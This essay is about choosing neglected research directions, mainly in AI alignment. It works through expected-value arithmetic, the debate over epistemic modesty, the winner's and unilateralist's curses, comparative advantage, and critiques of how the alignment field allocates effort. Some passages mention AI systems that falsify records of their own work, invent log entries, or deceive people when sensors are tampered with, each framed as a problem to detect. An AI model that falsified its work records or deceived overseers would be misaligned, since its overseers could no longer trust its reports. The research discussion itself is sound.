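A bet that will probably fail can still be the best one available. Suppose a safe project has a 50% chance of a result worth 3 units of risk reduction, so its expected value is 1.5. A contrarian project with a 2% chance of a result worth 100 units is better, because its expected value is 2. If its chance is only 1%, its expected value is 1, and the safe project is better.

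Nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of success from a 2% chance. Even a record of 100 similar bets with exactly one success would barely favour the lower figure, because that result would occur 37% of the time if the true rate were 1% and 27% of the time if it were 2%. The studies above are far less precise, with success rates ranging from about one in 10,000 for sleeping beauties to nearly one in four for drug ideas.

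The value of success is just as uncertain. This table gives the expected value of the contrarian project, which has to beat 1.5.

| Chance of success | Result worth 30 | Result worth 100 | Result worth 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 5 | 15 |

Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of three about both a project's chance of success and its payoff. That is enough for one to think the project a waste of time and the other to think it several times better than the safe one. An enthusiast can also justify almost any project by assuming a large enough payoff. It helps to estimate the chance and the payoff separately, and to ask someone who dislikes the idea to do the same.

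Facts about the particular case can matter more than the base rate. *ct-validation* cites an estimate that a drug idea with support from human genetics is about 2.6 times as likely as one without it to get from the first human trials to approval. Evidence that strong would raise a 1% chance to 2.6% and reverse the choice in the example.

What people learn from a failure counts too. Frankel and colleagues found that failed drug candidates, which companies usually value at zero, often have profitable successors. In the late 1970s, for instance, the Japanese company Sankyo developed a cholesterol drug called compactin, which it later dropped because of its harmful effects. Merck developed a similar molecule, which in 1987 became the first approved statin. The researchers identified successors by chemical similarity, which doesn't prove that every successor depended on the earlier failure. Still,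 if a well-documented contrarian failure were worth 0.6 and people learned nothing from a failed safe project, the 1% project would be worth about 1.6, slightly more than the safe one.

People who could take on a risky project may avoid it even when it has the higher expected value. Krieger and colleagues found that patents on more novel drugs were worth about 10% more for each standard deviation of novelty, despite the drugs' lower chance of approval. Companies still developed many close copies of existing drugs. When an expansion of American public health insurance raised some companies' expected income, they developed more novel drugs, including drugs for children, who weren't covered by the expansion. This suggests they had been avoiding good but risky projects because they couldn't comfortably afford the failures.

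A researcher is in a weaker position than a drug company. Someone who makes ten separate three-year bets in a career, each with a 2% chance of success, has an 82% chance of never succeeding. A funder who backs 50 such bets has a 64% chance of at least one success, if the bets don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption. The funder can therefore accept odds that would be hard on an individual researcher.

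Researchers can improve their odds by testing a direction before committing all three years to it. Suppose the direction has a 1.5% chance of success, which gives the two projects in the example equal expected value. Suppose also that a quick test would give a good result 90% of the time if the direction will succeed and 30% of the time if it won't. A good result would raise the chance of success to 4.4%, and a bad one would lower it to 0.2%. A researcher who runs the test and then picks the better project has an expected value of about 2.4, compared with 1.5 for choosing either project without it. If the test takes a month, it is almost certainly worth running.

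## Should a researcher trust their own judgement against the field's?

A researcher who likes an unworked direction might give it a 40% chance of success, while the colleagues who passed it over might give it 5%. Whether it seems worth pursuing depends on which estimate the researcher uses. Advocates of epistemic modesty think the researcher's own opinion should count for about as much as any one colleague's. Yudkowsky, who argues against modesty in the last part of *Inadequate Equilibria*, thinks how much it should count depends on whether the colleagues were in a good position to get the answer right.

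### The case for deferring

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes the strongest position. Lewis argues that on almost any question, you should believe what your equals and betters on that subject believe on balance, and count your own view as one more among theirs.

In his main example, Adam and Beatrice disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They are equally good at identifying trees, and each has heard all the other's arguments. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that the two are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60%. If they had the same argument about 10,000 trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference than by favouring either of them. Adam also knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, so he should say 60% too.

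Adam already used the shape of the leaves to reach his 80%. If he averages the two estimates and then moves back towards 80% because he finds the leaves so convincing, he counts them twice.

If people's errors are independent, the average of ten estimates has about a third of the error of a single estimate, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Averaging helps much less in a field where everyone has read the same papers. If twenty opinions contain only as much information as two independent ones, averaging them reduces the error by only about 30%.

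Lewis admits that simple averaging can fail when people have different evidence. Suppose two coins are tossed. You learn that the first is heads and a friend learns that the second is heads, so you each say there is a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but once you hear each other's answers you can both be certain, because either of you would have said 0% if your coin had been tails. Two researchers who have noticed different things about a direction may be in a similar position, and they will learn more if they share what they noticed as well as their estimates.

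Lewis also thinks that confidence in an argument is weak evidence that it is right. In one poll, 38 American economists were fairly evenly split on whether a minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment. They all know the first-year argument that it must hurt low-paid workers, because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than that wage, so they probably also know something that a first-year student doesn't. Similarly, a newcomer with a seemingly decisive argument for an unworked direction may find that specialists heard it years ago and thought it weak.

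He asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Showing that they have a poor record isn't enough unless yours is better. If they are biased, you may have the same bias, and even if you don't, they may know so much more that they are still right more often.

### Whose opinion counts?

Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, defends the milder rule that you should believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would choose these people by signs that most people accept, such as academic or business success, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. Such people would usually defer to specialists on technical questions.

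This rule lets you disagree with what these people think now, provided that your evidence would change their minds. You find out by trying to persuade them, and winning an argument doesn't count as persuading them. The world's cleverest creationist could beat an ordinary high-school student in a debate about evolution, and the student would still be right not to change their mind.

Beckstead gives people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons, because a practice can work for reasons its users don't know. Villagers in Java treated night blindness in children by dripping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, which is rich in vitamin A, but didn't consider this part of the treatment.

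Unlike the villagers, who could see whether the children's sight improved, a researcher with a bad feeling about an untried direction has had no feedback on it. Their unexplained hunch therefore deserves less trust than one in a field with quick results, so the earlier advice to ask researchers exactly why they rejected a direction still applies.

Wei Dai raised a harder case in the comments on Beckstead's essay. Several film studios backed Blu-ray partly because of a copy-protection system called BD+, which one analyst expected to last ten years. Somebody broke it a month after the first discs using it came out. Dai thinks most cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless. The consultants who checked BD+ may have said only that they couldn't break it, because it would have been embarrassing to add that somebody else probably could. Beckstead accepted that his method might have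 given the studios the wrong answer, because they couldn't find out what the best specialists thought.

The same thing can happen to a newcomer who asks about a direction nobody is working on. A researcher who says "I can't see how to do it" may mean only that, but the newcomer takes it to mean that it can't be done.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In that discussion, Yudkowsky said he would have asked Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, instead of polling clever graduates. He doubted that any fixed rule could identify the right people to trust. If he is right, someone who defers to others still relies on their own judgement to choose them.

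Lewis concedes much of this. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would probably have said that nobody was about to build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. To know which group to believe, you needed some idea of whether the question was about explosives or physics. An alignment researcher similarly has to choose between machine-learning professors, engineers at AI companies and people who have spent years on alignment theory.

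Yudkowsky also objects that modesty treats every disagreement as symmetrical. If two people each think the other is unreasonable, that fact alone favours neither, but there is usually other evidence about who is right. Scott Alexander gives an extreme example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017). About half of Americans reject evolution, so a person who looked only at the disagreement would have to be only 50% confident in it.

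Yudkowsky worries most that capable people will see a plain error and then persuade themselves it isn't one. He recommends spending most of your time on the question itself, less on how reliable you and the experts are, and very little on whether you are fit to judge anyone's reliability.

Yudkowsky is willing to depart a long way from informed opinion on his own judgement. In the comments on Beckstead, he was happy to say that informed opinion gave about a 40% chance that quantum mechanics describes a single world rather than many parallel ones, and that further arguments reduced this to less than 1%. For a shift that large, the arguments would have to favour many worlds by at least 66 to 1. Another commenter replied that great physicists had debated the question for nearly a century without agreeing. To be that confident, Yudkowsky would have to think that most of them had never heard his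 argument, that they had no comparable arguments, or that he was far more rational than they were.

### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's opening example of an outsider who knew better is his own view of the Bank of Japan. Before 2013, he believed that the Bank was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. He had read economics blogs and decided that Scott Sumner and other critics of the Bank were right. A friend, who had seen him make contrarian claims that turned out badly wrong, objected that an ageing population or heavy regulation might explain Japan's slow growth.

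Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume the Bank was right. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could change the policy. Investors who spotted the mistake couldn't profit from it either, because share prices already reflected it.

In 2013 the Bank of Japan's new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP, which had been falling, immediately grew by 2.3%. Reviewers accepted this. Slate Star Codex repeated that the economy had "instantly improved", and Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, also took the blogger to have been right. On Econlib, Sumner (2017) had praised Yudkowsky's imaginary dialogue with a central banker.

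More than five years later, Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett saw no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The Bank also failed to sustain inflation at its 2% target until at least 2022.

Sumner still thought the new policy had raised real GDP, but he said the figure of trillions of dollars was too high. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, quotes this reply and thinks the episode illustrates the value of modesty well.

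Yudkowsky may well have been right about the policy, since Barnett doesn't think the Bank was wrong to print more money. But he exaggerated what was at stake and then misread the data he thought proved him right. A researcher who tests their own unpopular idea can easily make the same mistakes, so it is safer to write down beforehand what would count as success and let somebody else judge the result.

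Even if the example had held up, it would have little bearing on directions nobody works on. Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank, so Yudkowsky only had to choose between two groups of experts. He says this takes far less work than making an original contribution to a healthy field. For a direction nobody works on, there may be no second group to choose. The lamps he built for his wife are a closer comparison, and he didn't have to trust anyone's opinion about them because he could test them by switching them on.

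### An excuse for every field

Efficient-market reasoning can prove too much. Slate Star Codex gives a mock proof that nothing is wrong with science, because if something were, somebody with money could set up a better version and collect the Nobel Prizes, and nobody has. The same argument would also prove, falsely, that American hospitals are cheap and American cities have excellent public transport.

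Yudkowsky's account of bad incentives explains why such proofs fail, but it has the opposite weakness. In every field, researchers want publications and funders want prestige, so anyone whose idea has been ignored can blame one or the other. Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an inadequate world*, a later chapter of the book, that building this kind of model is "a pretty perilous undertaking".

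A plausible story about why a field has ignored a direction is weak evidence that the direction is good. Suppose you could blame incentives for the neglect of 90% of the directions that a field has wrongly ignored, and 80% of those it has rightly ignored. Finding such a story for your own direction would then raise its chance of being good from 10% to only 11%. More specific evidence can be much stronger. Suppose that for 30% of wrongly ignored directions, but only 5% of rightly ignored ones, you could find a capable person who wanted to do the work and lost their funding for unrelated reasons. Finding such a person for your own direction would raise the chance from 10% to 40%.

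Lewis adds that bad incentives seldom make experts worse than amateurs. A drug company wants evidence that its product works, whether or not it does, but that evidence is easier to get if the drug works. He also points out that most cranks have a story about why the establishment ignores them.

Aaronson liked the book but doubted that incentives explain most failures. In about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he eventually found one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If research is similar, a direction may be empty just because one influential person dislikes it. A researcher might learn that from a few conversations, but not from analysing the field's incentives.

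Modesty is just as easy to reinterpret after the fact. Whenever an outsider turns out to be right, a defender of modesty can find some experts who agreed with the outsider and say those were the people to trust. Lewis admits in a footnote that choosing the experts offers "plenty of fudge factors".

Track records would be better evidence for either side, but nobody in the dispute has collected them. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty more seriously if he saw modest people outperform everyone else. Alexander thinks this misses the point, because modesty is supposed to prevent disasters. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, and each time his family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it. Not buying one didn't make him rich, but it kept him from wasting his money. Alexander compares Yudkowsky's argument to a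 book that recommends buying shares because Warren Buffett did.

Lewis thinks that even the best-regarded contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance. He gives no figures, and his impression may be no more reliable than Yudkowsky's. Bayesian Investor's review *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) takes a position in between. The reviewer wasn't convinced that modesty is generally harmful, but thought the book helped to identify areas where it is. He expected both modesty and arrogance to do most harm in tasks unlike anything humans evolved to do, such as planning a start-up, and choosing a research direction seems to be another such task.

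### One direction, two estimates

Suppose Maya wants to adapt the methods accountants use to detect faked books so that they can catch AI systems that falsify records of their own work. Suppose also that nobody is working on this. Maya thinks the idea has a 40% chance of success. Five alignment researchers who have considered it each say 5%.

If Maya followed Lewis, she would count herself as one of six equals and put the chance at 11%, or at 17% if the other five opinions were worth only two independent ones. If she followed Beckstead, she would first show the other five her evidence and see whether they changed their minds. If she followed Yudkowsky, she would ask whether they had any reason to look closely and whether their objections made sense. Suppose she decides they had barely thought about it and settles on 30%.

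Say success would be worth 10 units of risk reduction, and a safe project of the same length has an expected value of 1.5, as in the earlier example. Maya can also run a one-month pilot, which gives a good result 90% of the time if the direction will succeed and 30% of the time if it won't. The table leaves out the value lost by spending a month on the pilot, which is less than 0.1 units.

| What Maya does | Expected value at 11% | Expected value at 30% |
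|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe project | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Commits to her own direction now | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Runs the pilot, then picks the better project | 1.9 | 3.5 |

Without a pilot, Maya would choose the safe project under Lewis's method and her own project under Yudkowsky's. Under either method, she should run a pilot if she can, and its result would then lead her to the same decision. A good result would raise her project's chance of success to 27% under Lewis's method and 56% under Yudkowsky's, and either is high enough to continue. A bad result would lower it to 2% or 6%, and she should stop in both cases.

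The two methods lead to different decisions when many independent people are very sceptical. If 20 researchers had separately said 1%, Lewis's method would give Maya about 3%. Even a good pilot would then raise the chance to only 8%, so the safe project would still be better. With these payoffs, the pilot is pointless if the chance starts below about 6%.

Above that level, all three writers leave room for her to try. Beckstead says his view is weakest where an unconventional bet has a large upside, costs little and produces a result reasonably soon. He thinks a few such bets may make sense even when nobody else is convinced. Yudkowsky spent about $600 on his wife's lamps, and wrote afterwards that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

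Lewis suggests keeping two probabilities, one based on how the evidence looks to you and one that takes everyone else's opinion into account. Maya could explore her idea because it looks 40% likely to her, but use 11% when betting her own money. Lewis thinks this kind of work is valuable even if each person will probably fail, because one of them may find something. He quotes Sumner, the blogger Yudkowsky had trusted, who does much the same in economics, arguing for his own theories but saying that an economist who became dictator should follow the consensus.

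When colleagues ask what she thinks, Maya should tell them 40%, because reporting her adjusted number distorts the group's opinion. Suppose Adam believes 80%, and Beatrice and Charlie each believe 40%. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice has already averaged her view with Adam's and reports 60%, Charlie's average will be 60%, because it counts part of Adam's opinion twice. In a comment under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader describes unpublished simulations of people guessing a cow's weight in turn. The more each person deferred to the average of earlier guesses, the more slowly the group approached the right answer.

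Maya can also learn things from a pilot that she didn't think to test. Yudkowsky tells start-up founders to have a testable hypothesis before they show users a prototype. Aaronson disagrees, because users may reveal a problem nobody had considered, such as being unable to create an account. He thinks scientists also need time to play with a system before they know what to test. Maya might find that the accounting methods fail on AI records but reveal some other kind of error.

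Maya's confidence matters more once she asks for three years of funding or encourages students to join her. Lewis suspects that few people can spend years on an idea they expect to fail, and that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident. Maya's funder doesn't have to share her confidence. The funder can settle some of the disagreement cheaply with a bet that Lewis credits to Pablo Stafforini. Maya and a sceptic agree on an expert and pay them to read her case. If the expert's opinion moves substantially towards Maya's, the sceptic pays the fee; otherwise Maya pays.

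## What would you have to know that others do not?

Maya, who wants to use accountants' methods to catch AI systems that falsify their records, could have two reasons to pursue a direction nobody else is working on. One is private information, meaning relevant evidence or skill that the rest of the field lacks. If she has it, the direction may be more promising than her colleagues think. The other is comparative advantage, meaning that, compared with the people who could work on it instead, she is better suited to this direction than to others. She may then still be right to take it even if everyone agrees that it is mediocre.

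### When someone accepts your bet

Suppose a grain trader receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions he will find no trade worth making. The conditions are that traders have already made every trade they need for other reasons, such as insurance against a bad harvest, that they don't enjoy risk, and that they agree on what any piece of evidence would mean. Each must also know that the other finds the trade acceptable, know that the other knows this, and so on. Any new trade would then be only a bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side would be evidence that he would lose. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

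Milgrom and Stokey illustrate it with a bet between two people. In a concrete version, Dana wins a dollar from Eli if the price of wheat rises and pays him a dollar if it falls. The crop can be in one of five states.

| State of the crop | How likely it is | Chance that the price rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Dana can't tell state 1 from state 2, or 3 from 4. Eli can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the true state is 3. Dana knows only that it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of a rise at 67%. Eli knows only that it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of a fall at 67%. Both therefore want to bet at even odds.

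Each would lose interest after considering when the other would accept. In state 1, Eli knows that the price will probably rise, and he refuses. So if Dana knows that the state is 1 or 2 and Eli accepts, the state must be 2, where she usually loses, and she should refuse as well. Dana would likewise refuse in state 5, so Eli should refuse whenever he can't tell 4 from 5. Both would then accept only in state 3, where the bet is worth nothing to either of them, so they won't bet at all if they dislike risk even slightly.

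### Nobody takes the other side of a research project

Nobody bets against Maya when she starts work. Colleagues who didn't pursue the direction lose nothing if she succeeds, so they have had little reason to check whether she is right. Eli had a dollar at stake and a report in front of him, but some of Maya's colleagues may never have thought about her idea. So the theorem can't show that a direction is bad just because nobody is working on it.

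The lesson does apply when somebody who knows more than Maya offers her a project. A supervisor may give a new student the topic that nobody else in the group wanted, or a team may look for someone to take over its half-finished work. She should ask why they are willing to give it up. The answer may be harmless, such as that the team's lead has changed jobs.

Even if the answer is discouraging, she may be right to accept. Milgrom and Stokey assume that what people trade is worth the same whatever its new owner does with it. Bond and Eraslan drop this assumption in *Information-based trade* (2006). In their example, the world is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state, and a firm needs a different strategy in each. The right strategy earns 2 in the good state and 1 in the bad state, and the wrong one earns nothing. The owner and a possible buyer each have private evidence that is right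 75% of the time.

An owner whose evidence points to the bad state expects to earn 0.75 by keeping the firm, so they accept an offer of 0.80. The buyer can infer the owner's evidence from the acceptance and combine it with their own to choose a strategy. The firm is then worth at least 0.90 to the buyer, so both sides gain.

A research direction is more like this firm than like a bet on wheat. If a team gave up because it had too few training examples, that is evidence against the direction, but a successor also learns what to change.

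### What private information looks like

Knowing why earlier people stopped can therefore be a good reason to enter a direction, especially if the obstacle has since gone. Maya might also have an unpublished result, such as a small experiment in which her method caught a model inventing log entries. Or she might know a method that her colleagues don't. Fraud auditors know that in many genuine accounts about 30% of the figures begin with a 1, and that people who make figures up tend to start too few of them with a 1. If Maya used to be an auditor, she can test in an afternoon whether language models make the same mistake. Radford Neal blames the same kind of gap in knowledge for the late adoption of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

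New tools and data give the shortest-lived advantage. Someone with early access to a model or a private set of records may be the only person able to try an idea until the model or records are released.

Information can be private even when anyone could look it up. In 2001 the investor Michael Burry searched news stories for court cases and found Avant!, a software company in legal trouble over stolen code. It had $100 million in cash and generated another $100 million a year, yet the market valued it at only $250 million. Burry began buying at $12 a share and bought more as the price fell. Within months another company took Avant! over at $22. Burry could say exactly what he knew, and he could explain that other investors had missed it because the scandal frightened them off. A newcomer who can't do the same for a research direction probably has a hunch rather than private information.

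How far the information should change Maya's mind depends on how many people had already turned the direction down. Suppose she has a result that is ten times as likely if the direction is good as if it is bad. In the earlier example, two refusals left a 7% chance that the direction was good, and her result would raise that to about 43%. Twenty independent refusals left a 0.2% chance, which her result would raise to only about 2%. To reach 43% in that case, she would need evidence nearly 400 times as likely if the direction is good as if it is bad.

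Tenfold evidence is already hard to get. A good result from the one-month pilot in the earlier examples is only threefold evidence. Two such pilots with unrelated errors would give ninefold evidence if both went well.

She also has to be sure that the others hadn't seen a similar result. If the 20 people who declined had seen one, they declined in spite of it, and she can't multiply the odds by ten again.

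### The most optimistic of twenty

Thaler (1988) suggests an experiment in which an economics teacher fills a jar with coins and auctions it to the class. The average bid will very probably be well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will be above it.

This is the winner's curse, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described in 1971. An extract from *The Winner's Curse* in Fortune (2025) explains how they came across it. When the company won an auction for drilling rights, it usually found less oil than it expected. It had bid on many sites, but it won only where its geologists were more hopeful than everyone else's.

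Research directions aren't auctioned, but the person who thinks most highly of an empty direction is the most likely to enter it. If 20 people judge a direction and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate is too high by 1.87 standard deviations on average, according to the table *Expected values of normal order statistics*. With five people, the figure is 1.16. Shared errors reduce the overestimate, which averages about 1.4 standard deviations for 20 people at the correlation of 0.47 used earlier.

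Bad directions therefore usually have some supporters. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study cases where any member of a group can act for all of them, so the most optimistic member decides. Suppose a project would do harm, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error in people's judgments. One person has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one person does is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20.

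Maya can correct for this in two stages, first for her own errors and then for what the others thought. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, deal with the first. Someone who compares many options and picks the one that looks best will be disappointed on average, because the top estimate probably got there partly by luck. With 30 options that are in fact equally good, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, as Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, reports. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to average each estimate with what you would have expected before looking. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, gives the weight that the estimate should get:

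weight = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Suppose the true values of directions have an average equal to the value of Maya's safe project and a standard deviation of 1 unit, and her errors also have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The weight is then one half. If she estimates that her direction is 2 units better than the safe project, she should expect it to be 1 unit better.

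Estimates are probably less accurate for empty directions than for busy ones, because nobody has published results to check them against. titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities that were equally good on average, with errors four times as large for half of them. The charity with the highest estimate came from this speculative half 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A newcomer who ranks busy and empty directions in one list should expect a similar bias toward empty directions at the top.

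The second stage matters if other people have also judged the direction. The last column of this table gives the value Maya should expect if she starts with an estimate of 2 and then learns that equally good, independent judges all gave lower estimates.

| Judges, including Maya | Average overshoot of the highest estimate | What Maya should expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
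| 10 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Counting refusals, as in the earlier worked example, also takes the same 19 opinions into account. Maya should use only one of the two methods, because using both would count those opinions twice.

All these figures depend on guesses. As titotal points out, nobody ever sees the true values of the options, so it is hard to know how widely they vary or how large the errors are. A correction based on bad guesses could be worse than no correction.

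Maya can also stop after a month, which makes a mistake less harmful. Bostrom and colleagues consider the problem milder when people can undo what they have done. It is worst for irreversible actions such as publishing a dangerous method, where an enthusiast who disagrees with everyone else has good reason to hold off. Bostrom and colleagues also accept that mavericks may have done more good than harm in the past, if scholars were otherwise too deferential.

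If everyone corrected for the curse, good directions could go unworked too. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* imagines a researcher who likes an idea but notices that her view matters only if nobody else acts. She concludes that the others must all dislike the idea, and stays out. But if the others reason the same way, they would stay out whatever they thought of it. She then learns nothing from their absence, so she should go ahead, and the argument starts again.

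People can escape the loop if each person who likes the idea acts only some of the time. If there are 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and the idea is equally likely to be good or bad, each person who likes it should act about 15% of the time. A good idea then goes untried 18% of the time, and somebody tries a bad one 43% of the time. If the same 15 people took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Maya will therefore learn more by asking her colleagues what they think than by inferring their views from their absence.

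### Taking the less promising direction

None of this matters much if Maya's reason is comparative advantage. Two other researchers, Lena and Omar, could each fill the one open post on a team in a popular direction or work on an empty direction. The table shows how much each would achieve in a year, in units of risk reduction.

| | Post in the popular direction | Empty direction |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 10 | 6 |
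| Omar | 9 | 1 |

Lena is better than Omar at both, and she would achieve more in the popular direction than in the empty one. But if she takes the post, Omar has to work on the empty direction, and together they achieve 10 + 1 = 11. If she leaves the post to him, they achieve 6 + 9 = 15. So Lena should take the less promising direction, even if she agrees with everyone else about how promising it is.

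The result depends on r, the chance that someone like Omar is available. If Lena takes the post, the expected total is 10 + r, and if she takes the empty direction, it is 6 + 9r. The two are equal when r is 0.5, so she should take the post if r is below 0.5. She can estimate r by asking the team how strong its second choice was. Teams that turn away many good applicants can most easily do without her.

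What a person or organisation gives up also matters. OpenAI could sensibly bet on scaling partly because its alternatives were worse than DeepMind's. A researcher with a rare offer from a leading team gives up more by entering a direction nobody is working on than one who would otherwise write a paper much like ten others.

### Rare combinations of skills

If Lena is so well suited to the empty direction, why hasn't somebody equally well suited already taken it? Alignment researcher John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* offers an answer. It is very hard to become one of the world's top experts in either proteomics (the study of proteins) or macroeconomic modelling, but much easier to become good enough at both that nobody else is better at the two together. Such a person is on the Pareto frontier, meaning that anyone who beats them at one skill is worse at the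 other. They may be the best-qualified person in the world for a problem that needs both.

There are also far more combinations of specialities than people to fill them. A hundred specialities have only a hundred top experts, but they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. So even if everyone looks for a combination of their own, most combinations will remain unfilled.

The effect is large in a small field. Suppose one in 100 of the roughly 600 technical AI safety researchers knows fraud auditing well, one in 50 has trained models to keep records, and the two skills are unrelated. The expected number of people with both is 600 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.12. If seeing the point of Maya's direction requires both skills, hardly anyone has turned it down for a good reason, however many people have heard of it.

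Wentworth names two limits on the advantage of combining skills. The first is elbow room. If one person is slightly better than you at statistics and slightly worse at gerontology, the study of ageing, and another is the reverse, you have an advantage on very few problems. The second is the density of useful problems. Somebody may well be the best table-tennis player among sprinters, but few problems call for both skills. You also don't need to be on the frontier, because the people who are better than you at both skills may be busy with something else.

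Combinations of skills are less rare than the arithmetic implies, because the skills needn't belong to one person. An alignment researcher who knows no accounting can call an auditor. Wentworth notes that academics often find good problems just by working with someone from another department. Maya's advantage, then, is mainly knowing that the problem exists and whom to call.

People are also likely to overrate their own fit. Almost anyone can find some combination of skills at which they are the best in the world, and then they have a motive to believe that an important problem needs it. The winner's curse applies here too, because researchers who enter an empty direction because it seems to fit them are disproportionately those who overestimated their fit. If Lena would achieve 2 units in the empty direction rather than 6, both choices give the same total of 11, and her apparent advantage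 came entirely from overestimating her fit.

Even if she judges her skills correctly, she may work less well alone. An empty direction has no experienced supervisor who can warn her early that she is heading for a dead end, and few reviewers who could spot a subtle error. If this halves what she achieves, from 6 to 3, the total is 12, barely better than if she had taken the post.

Maya can get some of that help by dividing the work into parts that other people can judge. An auditor can tell her whether her test would catch a human fraudster, and a machine-learning researcher can tell her whether her falsified logs look like anything a real model would produce. Neither can say whether the whole direction is worth three years, but together they can catch most of the mistakes that a mentor would have caught early.

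## Which alignment directions are said to be wrongly empty, and is the charge fair?

Alignment researchers are among the harshest critics of how their field chooses its directions. One is John Wentworth, who wrote the essay on rare combinations of skills. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he compares most AI safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because that's where the light is. Wentworth thinks they pick problems where effort produces visible results and leave alone those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

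### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's main explanation doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the cameras and other sensors people use to check on it have been tampered with. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

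Suppose 50 people start on the hard problem and 50 on the easy one. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second give up each year, about five people are left on the hard problem after two years and 32 on the easy one. Half the newcomers started on the hard problem, but only 12% of those who remain are working on it.

Wentworth admits that the easy problem might still be the right one to work on. The same number of people would work on each problem whether or not the hard one mattered. So the shortage of people working on the hard problem is evidence that progress on it is difficult, which is a good reason for a newcomer to be cautious, but it isn't evidence of whether the problem is important.

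He also thinks people avoid hard problems without really trying them. Carol reads about eliciting latent knowledge and wonders how anyone could solve it without trusting the sensors at all. For a few seconds she has no idea where to begin, so she turns to an easier version and justifies the switch afterwards. Similarly, if two experts disagree about AI risk, the head of an AI company will tend to adopt whichever view is easier to reconcile with building AI quickly.

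Wentworth blames recruitment most of all. He says most newcomers have come through university effective altruism clubs and are fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. In his experience, people need roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc before they can see a way into the hardest problems, because they have to borrow mathematical tools from other subjects.

The essay has a large gap, which Wentworth points out himself. He assumes that most researchers are looking in the wrong place and refers readers who disagree to other posts, so he is explaining something that many of his colleagues don't think is happening.

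### The opposite complaint

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, also complained that hardly anyone was working on the central problem. He estimated about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. He thought too many of the 300 were doing abstract theory with little connection to real models. He doubted that work on decision theory or elaborate mathematical proofs would help, since almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments.

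Aschenbrenner wasn't satisfied with most of the experimental work either. The standard way of training models to behave relies on people rating their answers, and people won't be able to rate the work of systems much more capable than themselves. He wanted researchers to think about which methods could still work at that point and then test them on current models. His example was a technique for detecting, without human ratings, whether a model is being honest.

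Between them, Wentworth and Aschenbrenner dismiss most of the field. They agree that too few people are working out how to align AI systems more capable than humans, but they would recommend nearly opposite research to a newcomer. A newcomer who hears that "nobody is working on the real problem" therefore needs to ask what the speaker thinks the real problem is.

The field has since moved away from theory, at least in numbers. Agent foundations has shrunk, and Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, adjusting current models according to what they produce. Most of them are on the teams that prepare models for release. Their approach depends on many assumptions, including that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice. So the added researchers have mostly not gone into the work Aschenbrenner asked for.

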